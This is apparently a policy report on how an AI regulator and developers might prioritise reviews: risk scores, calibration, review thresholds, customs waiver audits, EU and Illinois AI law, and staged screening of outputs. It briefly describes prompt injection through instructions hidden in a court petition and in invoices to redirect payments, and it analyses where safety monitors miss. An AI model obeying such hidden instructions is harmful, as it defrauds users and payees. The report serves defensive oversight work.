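Late entries and uneven research can distort a score. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, including a wrongful arrest from June 2021. The regulator should use the date of the event rather than the date it was added. It should also not treat a cluster of new entries as a trend, because editors research some subjects and countries more closely than others.

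The other problem is duplication. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), or about four per incident. The database uses a neural network to suggest when a new report concerns an event it already has. It can record a repeat of the same failure at another time or place as a *variant*, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics. A variant is some further evidence of risk, but another article about the same event is not.

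### Threat information and when it expires

Incident records show what has already gone wrong, and they often arrive after a long delay. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) objects that even mandatory reports can take 2 to 15 days, when an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes. The regulator has to get threat information faster, for example through direct contact with security agencies and developers.

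Customs' strategic and tactical rules suit this purpose. In May 2026 someone reportedly hid instructions in a Brazilian labour-court petition to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. A strategic rule might give a permanently higher score to any system that reads documents from strangers and can act on what it reads. If the regulator then learned that a criminal group was copying the trick to redirect payments, a tactical rule could immediately raise the scores of systems that read invoices and can send money. The regulator can find those systems only if the declared data already cover tools and permissions.

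A tactical rule should also expire. Otherwise, old warnings accumulate until they raise the scores of most systems, and the score no longer separates them. There seems to be no established standard for how long an AI threat report should count. A sensible default would be to set a review date, perhaps 90 days ahead, and drop the rule unless someone renews it with new evidence. The regulator could end it earlier for a particular system once the developer has closed the loophole and someone has tested the repair. If the attack becomes routine, the rule should become strategic.

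### Working out one score

Suppose one of the 1,000 systems is an assistant that handles invoices. The base rate is 4%, so before looking at any details the regulator gives the assistant a 4% probability of having a fault. That is odds of 1 to 24, or 40 faulty systems to 960 sound ones.

The assistant can make payments without a person's approval. Suppose that is true of 24 of the 40 faulty systems (60%) and 192 of the 960 sound ones (20%). The feature is three times as common among faulty systems, so its *likelihood ratio* is 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 24 by 3 gives 3 to 24, or a probability of 11%. Counting gives the same answer, since 24 of the 216 systems with this feature are faulty.

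The regulator continues in the same way with three more pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 24 | 4% |
| Can pay without approval | 3 | 3 to 24 | 11% |
| Matches a past incident | 4 | 12 to 24 | 33% |
| New model since the last evaluation | 1.5 | 18 to 24 | 43% |
| Fits a current threat report | 2 | 36 to 24 | 60% |

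Multiplying is correct only if, among faulty systems and separately among sound ones, having one of these features does not make another more or less likely. The last row may not meet this condition. If the threat report describes the same event as the past incident, the regulator has counted that event twice and should drop the factor of 2, which leaves odds of 18 to 24, or 43%. If the report adds something, such as evidence that other criminals are copying the method, the right factor is probably between 1 and 2.

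Repeated news stories can cause much larger errors. With no other evidence, one matching incident raises the probability from 4% to 14%. If the regulator mistook four articles about that incident for four separate incidents, it would multiply the odds by 4 four times and arrive at 91%.

The same arithmetic can gradually reduce the effect of a threat report. If the regulator replaces the factor with its square root every 90 days, a factor of 2 becomes about 1.41 and then 1.19. The assistant's probability falls from 60% to 51% and then 47%, and it approaches 43% as the factor approaches 1.

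Finding no matching incident should lower the score, but often by very little. Suppose 40% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones have a match, which gives the ratio of 4 in the table. Then 60% of faulty systems and 90% of sound ones have no match, a ratio of 0.67. If the records are so thin that only 4% of faulty systems and 1% of sound ones have a match, the ratio for a match is still 4, but the ratio for no match is 0.97, which barely lowers the score. Kornilova and colleagues also warn that finding no matching incident does not show that a system is free of risk.

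### Choosing the weights

The likelihood ratios above are invented, so a regulator would need to choose its own, perhaps by asking experts. CBP had little choice but to do this. As of 2012, no officer had found a true security threat in a cargo container, so CBP could have learned the weights for such a threat only from substitutes, such as other contraband. An AI regulator in its first year is in much the same position. It can ask experts how many of 100 faulty systems, and how many of 100 sound ones, would have a given feature. These questions are hard, but the answers have a definite meaning, and later reviews can correct them.

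Likelihood ratios also fit a points system like the one customs uses. The regulator can give each feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its ratio and add the weights, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. With base-2 logarithms, each point doubles the odds. The four ratios in the example become 1.58, 2, 0.58 and 1, a total of about 5.2 points.

A statistical model estimates the weights from completed reviews. Logistic regression, the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weights on the same logarithmic scale and adjusts them for features that tend to occur together, which reduces double counting. But it needs many examples of faults, and the regulator finds only about 12 a year. Suppose six of those 12 faulty systems can make payments without approval, along with six of the 38 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3.2. With four or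 eight such systems among the faulty ones, it would be 2.1 or 4.2. A year of reviews is therefore not enough to estimate even one weight precisely. The reviewed systems are also unrepresentative, because the score helped to choose them.

A language model can instead read the whole file and give a score. It can use free text that doesn't fit into a form's fields, and it needs no past reviews. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) because human review is increasingly impractical at that scale. The ratings are not always reliable. When the AIID compared a classification tool's severity ratings with human ones, the two differed widely on some incidents, partly because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

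For 1,000 systems and 50 reviews a year, a mixture of methods is probably best. Language models could extract facts from the documents, such as whether a system can spend money, and staff could check a sample. Experts could then supply the first likelihood ratios, and the regulator could revise them as reviews accumulate. This keeps the reasons for each score visible, which matters if a developer challenges a decision to review its system. A developer ranking millions of outputs has far more examples to learn from, so a trained model may well do better than expert weights.

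### Why 1-to-5 ratings can mislead

Many organisations ask experts for ratings from 1 to 5 instead. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use such ratings to prioritise failures that an automated attack on an AI model has already found:

priority = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

The first three ratings, including blast radius (how widely the harm would spread), run from 1 to 5, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A score of 4.2 or higher means top priority, and the next two bands start at 3.2 and 2.0. Zhang and colleagues present these numbers as one possible policy, which users can change.

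The formula is easy to apply, but some of its trade-offs are odd. Moving up one grade of severity adds 0.35, the same as 35 more percentage points of confidence. A failure with severity 5, blast radius 2, reproducibility 2 and confidence 0.5 scores 3.15 and falls in the third band. One with severity 2, blast radius 4, reproducibility 5 and confidence 1 scores 3.7 and falls in the second. A user may want this ordering, but the ratings give no evidence that it is right. Adding confidence also allows high confidence to offset low severity, whereas expected harm multiplies probability by severity.

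Multiplying the ratings can still rank systems in the wrong order of expected harm. Suppose likelihood ratings of 1 to 5 stand for probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and severity ratings of 1 to 5 stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of harm. System A has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3, so its expected harm is 20 units (20% of 100). System B has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5, so its expected harm is 100 units (1% of 10,000). Multiplying the ratings gives 12 for A and 10 for B, which ranks A higher, and adding them gives 7 for both.

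Grades show only an order, so relabelling them can change the ranking. If the organisation labelled the top severity grade 10 instead of 5, the second system's product would rise from 10 to 20 and the system would move into first place. Adding grades ranks systems by expected harm in one special case, when each step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same amount, because the grades then work like logarithms. Otherwise, the regulator should write down what each grade stands for and calculate with those values.

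### Calibration

A score of 60% should mean that about 60% of the systems with that score have a fault. A score has good *calibration* if predicted and actual frequencies agree like this across its whole range. A numerical total like the customs score is not meant as a probability, so it can rank cases without being calibrated. But when cases are ranked by value of review, poor calibration can reverse the order. Suppose one system has a score of 60% and a severity of 10, and another has a score of 10% and a severity of 50. Their expected harms are 6 and 5. If only 30% of systems scored at 60% have a fault, the first system's expected harm is really 3, and the second system should come first.

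Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured calibration for models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing an answer. They used six datasets, covering harmful prompts, attacks hidden in prompts, unsafe agent behaviour and the relevance of documents. They sorted the scores into ten ranges and calculated the *calibration error* as the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, weighting each range by its number of cases. They also measured ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

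| Model | Task (dataset) | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Harmful prompts (WildGuardMix) | 0.034 | 0.963 |
| Jev | Document relevance (SciDocs) | 0.290 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompt attacks (S-Labs) | 0.474 | 0.968 |
| Kev, original | Document relevance (StackOverflow) | 0.051 | 0.599 |
| Kev, after further training | Document relevance (StackOverflow) | 0.160 | 0.810 |

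Jev's maker claims that its probabilities are well calibrated. They were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on one set of harmful prompts, but by 18 points on another, called Aegis, and by 29 points on SciDocs. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a calibration figure from someone else's data, even for a similar task.

Scores can also be well calibrated without ranking cases well, and vice versa. Qwen3Guard ranked prompt attacks very well, but its scores were useless as probabilities. The original version of Kev had fairly accurate probabilities on StackOverflow but ranked cases only a little better than chance. If a regulator gave all 1,000 systems a score of 4%, the scores could be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help it choose which 50 to review.

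A simple statistical model did well in the same comparison. Messoudi and Mansar fitted a logistic regression separately to each dataset, and its calibration error was below 0.09 on five of the six. On the sixth, where it had 500 training examples instead of 2,000, the error was 0.151. Unlike most of the other models, it had the advantage of training on labelled cases from the dataset it was tested on. The result still suggests that a few hundred to a few thousand local examples can be more useful than a sophisticated model trained elsewhere. A developer can label that many outputs fairly quickly, but the regulator would need decades to review that many systems.

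Scores also need to be corrected for the base rate. Between 44% and 67% of the test cases in these datasets were positive, compared with 4% of the regulator's systems. Suppose a model is well calibrated on data in which half the cases are faulty, and it gives a system a score of 60%. That score raises the odds of a fault from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For the regulator's systems, the starting odds are 1:24, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives a probability of about 6%. This correction assumes that faulty and sound systems otherwise look the same in both settings, which is uncertain.

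The regulator can check its score by comparing predictions with review results, but the small number of reviews limits what it can learn. If ten systems have a score of 60%, it should expect six faults, though anything from three to nine would be unsurprising. It can pool several years of results and adjust the scores if they are consistently too high or low. Reviews of high-scoring systems cannot show whether a score of 2% is accurate, so the regulator has to use some of the 50 reviews on systems it would otherwise have skipped because of their low scores.

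## Setting thresholds for mandatory and discretionary review

With a calibrated score, the regulator knows roughly how likely each system is to have a fault. It still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify a review, which reviews are mandatory, and who may exempt a system from review.

### The break-even threshold

A review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

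probability of a fault × chance of preventing the loss × loss > cost

Dividing both sides by the second and third terms gives the lowest probability at which a review is worthwhile:

threshold = cost ÷ (chance of preventing the loss × loss)

The staff time a review takes and the loss it might prevent must be measured in the same unit. Suppose the regulator would give up 400 staff-days of other work to avoid the loss that a typical fault causes. If a review takes 20 staff-days and has a 0.5 chance of preventing the loss when there is a fault, the threshold is a fault probability of 20 ÷ (0.5 × 400) = 10%. At that probability, a review prevents 0.10 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 staff-days' worth of loss on average, which equals the time it takes.

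The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. It falls to 1% if the loss is 4,000 instead of 400, and rises to 50% if the chance of preventing the loss is 0.1 instead of 0.5. At a loss of 1,000, the threshold equals the base rate of 4%, so at any larger loss even a system picked at random is worth reviewing.

The loss is also the hardest input to estimate. If the regulator overstates every loss tenfold, the order of its list stays the same, but the threshold drops by a factor of ten. The formula is therefore a better guide to how large the budget should be than to which systems to review first.

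### How a fixed budget changes the threshold

Suppose 90 of the 1,000 systems score above 10%, and a fault in any of them would cause the same loss. All 90 are worth reviewing, but the regulator has the budget to review only 50. It reviews the 50 with the highest scores, the lowest of which is 15%. The effective threshold is now 15%, and the 10% figure no longer affects which systems are reviewed.

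The gap between the two thresholds shows what a larger budget would achieve. Reviewing the other 40 systems would take 800 staff-days. If their average probability is 12.5%, those reviews would prevent about 40 × 0.125 × 0.5 × 400 = 1,000 staff-days' worth of loss. The budget can also cover more reviews than are worthwhile. If only 30 systems scored above 10%, the regulator should stop at 30, apart from any reviews it does to check the score, and use the remaining time for something else.

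A single probability cutoff works only when losses and costs are similar across cases. Otherwise, the regulator should base the cutoff on the value of review. The examples below assume equal losses.

### Dividing the 50 reviews

The regulator may not want to give all 50 places to the highest scores. One possible division is 20 mandatory reviews, 22 discretionary reviews and 8 reviews of systems drawn at random. These would take 400, 440 and 160 staff-days respectively. This division is a starting point that no study has tested.

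Mandatory reviews are for systems with scores so high that staff should need a good reason to skip them. Suppose about 20 systems score above 30% in an ordinary year, and the regulator sets the threshold for mandatory review at 30%. That score is three times the break-even threshold, so even if a system's true probability were only 10%, the review would still be worth its cost.

Discretionary reviews let staff act on information that the score leaves out, such as a worrying conversation with a former employee. Staff can also follow the score and review the next 22 systems on the list. Random reviews provide information about systems that neither the score nor the staff would have picked. The section on testing the score discusses how many random reviews are needed.

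The eight random reviews replace reviews of the systems ranked 43rd to 50th, which each have about a 15% probability of a fault and so would contain about 1.2 faults in total. Eight systems drawn at random contain 0.3 on average. The regulator therefore finds about one fewer fault a year in exchange for learning whether its score works.

### When too many systems cross the line

The mandatory line is a fixed score, so the number of systems above it can change suddenly. Suppose the regulator learns in January that criminals are hiding instructions in invoices to redirect payments. Because the report is specific and well confirmed, the regulator multiplies the odds of a fault by 4 for every system that reads invoices and can send money. Any of these systems that scored between about 10% and 30% now scores above the 30% line. If 25 systems cross the line this way, 45 now need mandatory review,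 which leaves only five reviews for everything else.

The regulator might well find more faults that year, because the 25 extra systems are now riskier than the ones they displace. But it would have at most five random reviews, and none if staff used those five for systems they chose themselves. Half of its budget would go on one kind of attack, and it would learn less from each further review. If the report turned out to be wrong, much of that work would be wasted. It would be worse still if the report arrived in November, when the regulator had only five reviews left, because it would then have to break its own rule.

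Before US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) introduced new scoring rules in 2011, it estimated how many shipments they would class as high risk and how that would affect its workload, according to GAO. An AI regulator could similarly run a new rule on its whole list of systems before putting it into force. It would then know about the 45 systems in advance and could choose among three remedies.

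The first is a moving threshold, which the regulator raises until only 20 systems are above it. This protects the rest of the budget, but the standard becomes looser just as the danger grows, and developers can't tell in advance what score will lead to a review.

The second is a reserve. Suppose the regulator holds back ten of the 22 discretionary reviews for emergencies. If there has been no emergency by autumn, it uses them on the next systems in the ranking, and the only drawback is that it finds those systems' faults some months later. But ten reviews do not cover 25 extra systems, and a reserve large enough for 25 would delay half of the year's work.

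The third is a shorter first-stage review. Staff could spend two days on each of the 25 systems, testing only whether hidden instructions in an invoice can redirect a payment. That takes 50 staff-days. If ten systems fail and get a full review, the regulator can still do all 20 of its usual mandatory reviews, all eight random ones and nine discretionary ones.

| Remedy | Mandatory | Discretionary | Random | Systems above 30% with no mandatory full review |
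|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold | 20 | 22 | 8 | 25 |
| Reserve of ten | 30 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Two-day first stage | 30 | 9 | 8 | 15, each of which passed the short test |

The short test seems the best of the three when the threat is specific enough to test for. Its purpose is narrower than that of the one-day check of every system that an earlier section warned against, so a pass should count for less. At most, a pass returns the system to the score it had before the threat report. If the warning is too vague for a quick test to settle, a reserve is probably better. Whichever remedy it uses, the regulator should first set aside capacity for the random reviews, because they are the easiest to cut in a busy year.

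### How customs combines rules and discretion

Officers' duties depend on which of CBP's three risk classes a shipment falls into. The computer system automatically places a hold on high-risk shipments, and officers must have them examined unless they can justify a waiver. Officers must also read the records of medium-risk shipments, but they can decide whether to examine the cargo, as they can with low-risk shipments. At five of the six targeting units that GAO visited for its 2012 audit, officers did more than the policy required and ran searches to make sure someone looked at every shipment's record.

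In a mandatory examination, officers first scan the container with X-rays or gamma rays and check it for radiation. They unload and search it only if the image shows something unexplained. CBP can examine most of its high-risk shipments partly because of this staging and partly because there are few of them. From 2009 to 2013, they made up less than 1% of about 11.6 million shipments a year.

An officer can waive the examination on two grounds. One is a *standard exception*, which means the shipment belongs to a category on a secret list that CBP made in advance. The other is an *articulable reason*, which means the officer can state why this particular shipment is not really high risk, for example because of an error in its data. The port director or a deputy has to approve this second kind of waiver.

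Two features of this arrangement would be hard to copy for AI. A hold keeps the cargo in port until officers have dealt with it, but a deployed AI system stays in use while it waits for review, unless the regulator can suspend it. AI regulators also have no test that is as quick as an X-ray and works on every case.

### What auditors found

A 2015 GAO audit found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection examined the vast majority of high-risk shipments, but that officers applied the waiver rules inconsistently and often recorded waivers incorrectly.

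The first problem was that CBP's policy named the categories of standard exceptions without defining them. Each of the four targeting units that the auditors visited had worked out its own definitions, mostly from experience, so the same shipment could get a waiver at one port and an examination at another.

The second problem was with recording waivers for stated reasons. A 2007 memorandum specified which menu option officers should choose for these waivers, but some officers had never heard of it, so CBP could not separate the two kinds of waiver in its own data. CBP had no practical way to check whether officers used stated reasons "judiciously", as its policy required.

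The records were also unreliable in other ways. The auditors checked 40 shipments that CBP had recorded as waived and found that only 28 had been. Officers had examined three others without recording it, two had been neither examined nor waived, and seven did not belong in the high-risk class at all. The auditors did not choose these shipments at random, so the proportions may not hold nationally.

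CBP's internal checks missed most of this. Each port inspected a sample of its own shipments, usually no more than 20 for each question, regardless of the port's size. CBP then counted the share of ports' worksheets with no errors, so a port with one mistake counted the same as a port with 20. The compliance rate came out at over 93%, so CBP halved the frequency of the inspections.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, found a more extreme case in Houston, where nearly 60% of the port's 7,192 high-risk shipments in fiscal year 2013 went unexamined because of exceptions or waivers (*CBP's Houston Seaport Generally Complied with Cargo Examination Requirements*, 2015). GAO's national figure for high-risk shipments without a recorded examination was under 10%. Both figures can be correct because Houston handled only a small part of the national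 total, but they show that a national average can reveal little about one office.

The Houston report's title indicates that the port mostly followed the policy. Staff can comply with a mandatory rule while most of the cases it covers go unexamined. In a sample of 53 waivers from the port, 52 did not name the official responsible, and 21 gave an unsuitable reason or none. One standard exception was missing from the computer menu, so officers who used that exception had to pick a wrong option.

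*Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2010) had already reported poor records. Auditors asked for proof that officers had examined or waived 391 high-risk shipments, and CBP could not produce it for 57 of them. Most of those failures predated a policy change in May 2007.

CBP changed its procedures after the 2015 audit. According to GAO, supervisors now have to approve waivers for stated reasons in the computer system. A new policy sets criteria for exceptions and lists types of shipment that can never qualify. CBP can also produce a report for each port that counts the high-risk shipments that arrived, those that officers waived, and those with no recorded outcome. GAO accepted these changes as answers to its recommendations, but its follow-up includes no new measurement of how consistently officers apply the rules.

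None of these audits measured whether waived shipments were safer than examined ones. The officers in Houston may have been right to waive nearly all of the shipments they did, but nobody could know that without keeping good records and examining a few of the waived shipments.

### What a waiver should require

The break-even calculation also applies to waivers. If the regulator waives the review of a system that scores 30%, it can spend the 20 staff-days on the next system in the ranking, which scores about 15%. The waiver makes sense only if new evidence brings the first system below 15%. The odds of a fault would have to fall from 3:7 to about 3:17, so the evidence must be at least 2.4 times as common among sound systems as among faulty ones. Proof that the score rests on a mistaken entry could easily meet this standard, but a developer's assurance that it takes safety seriously would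 not, since developers of faulty systems would say the same.

Each waiver should include a reason from a defined list, the name of the person who approved it, the score at the time and the evidence that lowered the score. It should also expire when the system changes. Fully reviewing a few randomly chosen waived systems each year would be a useful check. If the regulator waives five of the 20 mandatory reviews, reviewing even one of them would give staff a reason to take care, though it would take many years to estimate how often the waivers were wrong.

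Waivers deserve more scrutiny than discretionary reviews because a mistaken waiver can lose more. If staff review a low-scoring system on a hunch and find nothing, the regulator loses at most the 20 staff-days. If they wrongly excuse a system with a 30% chance of a fault, they fail to prevent an expected loss worth 60 staff-days. Under CBP's similar policy, officers need approval to waive an examination for a stated reason, but can use their own judgement to examine a low-risk shipment.

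### Triggers in AI law

Laws on AI use simpler thresholds than a risk score. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has *high-impact capabilities* if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it and reduce the risks.

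Article 52 lets a provider argue, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risks despite the computing power used. The provider has to make the case, and the Commission then accepts or rejects it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, its performance on tests and its number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation.

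All of these steps determine whether the provider must evaluate its own model. Article 92 also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. Because this power is discretionary, a model can be above the compute threshold for years without any evaluation by the regulator.

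Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar laws, but of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires AI developers that meet two thresholds to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and it must have had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. A developer that skips the audit can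 be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. In this report's terms, the audit is a mandatory review of the developer's procedures, and the developer's systems may still not get a full review.

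The Act contains no waiver, but a developer can comply by instead following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. The substitute must also require independent audits. In November 2026, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reported that the country had no comprehensive federal framework. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September calls for external audits, but it is voluntary.

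Congress could still change what states may require of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. In November, one of its two sponsors published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of that month, according to the same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

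### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. Checking whether a model has crossed such a threshold requires an expensive test, whereas a developer knows how much computing power a model uses before training ends. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide what happens next.

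The Illinois Act requires large developers to define such thresholds themselves. From 2028, a large developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its framework can face the same fines as one that skips the audit. Developers can change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

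A developer must keep the promises in its framework while they remain in force, but it decides what to promise. A precise threshold is easier for an auditor to check and easier for the developer to break, so a developer worried about fines has some reason to keep its thresholds vague. The Act leaves room for this because it requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum standard for the thresholds.

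| Trigger | What follows | Mandatory, discretionary or waivable? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations | Provider evaluates its model | Mandatory, but waivable if the Commission accepts the provider's argument |
| EU: designation | Provider evaluates its model | Discretionary for the Commission, then mandatory for the provider |
| EU: insufficient information or a suspected systemic risk | Commission evaluates the model | Discretionary |
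| Illinois: more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Annual audit of compliance | Mandatory and not waivable, but an equivalent federal regime can replace it |
| Illinois: a developer's own capability threshold | Safeguards or reviews that the framework promises | Mandatory while the promise stands, but the developer can revise it |

### Fixed lines or judgement?

With a fixed threshold, a developer can tell in advance whether the Illinois audit applies to it, and an outsider can check this from two numbers. Officials also have little room to favour a company or give in to pressure from one.

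The threshold's simplicity makes it crude. The Illinois audit requirement exempts a start-up with a very dangerous model and $400 million in revenue but covers a larger company with a safer model. Developers may also try to stay just below a threshold, a problem discussed in a later section.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts are right, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will cover a large class within four years. A regulator that had to review every model above the threshold would face the same overload as the one with 45 mandatory reviews. The number of Illinois audits will grow more slowly because the duty applies to each developer,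 not each model. Developers also pay for the audits. The EU Act allows the Commission to change the Act's compute threshold without a new law. In Illinois, the state agency can only recommend changes to the legislature, in a yearly report that starts in 2029.

Reviewers can use judgement to consider facts that no rule anticipated. Officers at all six units in GAO's 2012 audit treated the risk score as a starting point and based their decisions on further research. Those at one unit feared that more automation would mean using their knowledge of local cargo less. But relying on judgement can lead to inconsistency when an organisation doesn't define its terms or keep records. The later audits found that four offices applied the same policy in different ways and that headquarters did not notice.

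It is probably best to use a fixed threshold to determine which cases staff must consider, then let staff decide what happens to them, with a written reason whenever they depart from the rule. The regulator in the example would publish a 30% threshold, grant waivers only on defined grounds, and write a short note explaining each discretionary choice. It should also record which 22 systems it would have selected by score alone. If the hit rate of the staff's own choices stays well below the rate predicted for those 22 systems, staff should follow the score more closely. With only 22 discretionary reviews a year, it will take several years to collect enough data for a useful comparison.

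## Screening outputs in stages

The developer of a popular chatbot or agent has too many outputs to build a file on each one, so it can screen them in stages. A *classifier*, a small and cheap model, scores every output. A stronger and slower model checks the outputs that the classifier flags, and people read the highest-ranked outputs that remain.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. That base rate of 0.01% is realistic for some harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. For this estimate, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. Such estimates are fragile because a labeller that wrongly flagged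 one harmless reply in 10,000 would add ten false cases per 100,000, more than the whole estimate.

The classifier in the example catches 95% of harmful outputs. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, is 1%. It sends 95 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones to the stronger model, or 10,094 in all. The stronger model catches 90% of the harmful outputs it receives and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, which leaves about 86 harmful outputs and 200 harmless ones. The list has shrunk from 1,000,000 outputs to about 286, and 30% of them are harmful.

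In general, let N be the number of outputs and b the base rate. The classifier has capture rate r₁ and false-alarm rate f₁, and the stronger model has r₂ and f₂. People read H outputs and find a share r₃ of the harmful outputs on the final list. Checking one output costs c₁ with the classifier, c₂ with the stronger model and c₃ with a human reader.

flagged by the classifier: F₁ = N × [b × r₁ + (1 − b) × f₁]

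flagged by both models: F₂ = N × [b × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂]

overall capture rate = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

cost = N × c₁ + F₁ × c₂ + H × c₃

If people can read only 100 of the 286 outputs and pick them at random, r₃ is 0.35 and they find about 30 harmful outputs. The two models together miss 14 or 15 harmful outputs, and random selection misses another 56. A perfect ranking would put all 86 remaining harmful outputs in the top 100, so the developer has more to gain from ranking the outputs better than from improving the two models.

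Suppose the classifier costs $0.0001 per output, the stronger model $0.01 and a human reading $5. The day's screening then costs $100 + $101 + $500 = $701. Running the stronger model on everything would cost $10,000 and would also produce a much longer list, as the last row of this table shows:

| Design | Outputs on the final list | Harmful ones among them | Found in 100 random readings |
|---|---|---|---|
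| As above | 286 | 86 | 30 |
| Classifier catches 99%, with 5% false alarms | 1,089 | 89 | 8 |
| Stronger model has 10% false alarms | 1,085 | 86 | 8 |
| Stronger model alone, on everything | 20,088 | 90 | 0.4 |

A more sensitive classifier puts three or four more harmful outputs on the list, but people find 22 fewer unless the list is well ordered. The third row may be closer to reality than the first, because the classifier has already wrongly flagged the harmless outputs that reach the stronger model. These probably look more dangerous than other harmless outputs and are harder to clear.

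### When capture rates multiply

In the example, the stronger model's 90% is its capture rate among harmful outputs that the classifier has flagged, so multiplying it by 95% is always correct. Developers often test each model separately, however. Multiplying those separate rates is correct only if the models' misses are independent among harmful outputs, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely.

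Suppose that, on the same 100 harmful outputs, the classifier misses five and the stronger model would miss ten. If the ten include all five, both models catch 90. If the misses don't overlap, both catch 85. Assuming independence gives 85.5, which is off by at most 4.5 outputs. The error can be much larger when capture rates are lower. With rates of 60% and 50%, independence gives 30%, but the true share caught by both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

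Overlap has the opposite effect when either of two checks can stop an output. At the same miss rates, independent checks would together catch 99.5%, but checks whose misses overlap completely would catch 95%, the same as the classifier alone.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for biological threats that scans all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools, and final answers. A fast classifier first flags content that concerns biology. A reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to a category of biological threat, if any applies, and determines whether the user may see it.

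The classifier therefore detects a topic, which is easier than recognising harm. OpenAI tested it on examples representing real traffic, with synthetic labels, and chose a cut-off that would catch at least 95% of biology content. It caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The card does not give the share of traffic flagged, but these figures imply that the classifier flags about 1.3 times the actual amount of biology content (0.960 ÷ 0.737). If 2% of a million outputs concerned biology, about 26,000 would go to the reasoning model.

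The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content, and its hit rate, the share of flagged content that was dangerous, was 64.7%. It was tested on hard cases labelled by biology experts, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. Multiplying 96.0% by 83.8% does not give the whole system's capture rate, because the 96.0% covers all biology content and the 83.8% covers unusually difficult examples. The hit rate would probably be much lower in live traffic, where dangerous requests are rarer.

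OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and extended it to cybersecurity. This time it reported results for the whole system, again on deliberately difficult examples. The last column is a calculation from OpenAI's figures:

| Area | Caught in the prompt | Caught in the response | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
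| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The card does not define "overall". If it means that at least one check caught the example, and both checks were run on the same examples, their misses overlap heavily. In cybersecurity, the response check missed 20.2% of examples. Under these assumptions, the prompt check caught only about 4% of those, although it caught 74.9% of all examples, so adding it to the response check catches almost nothing more.

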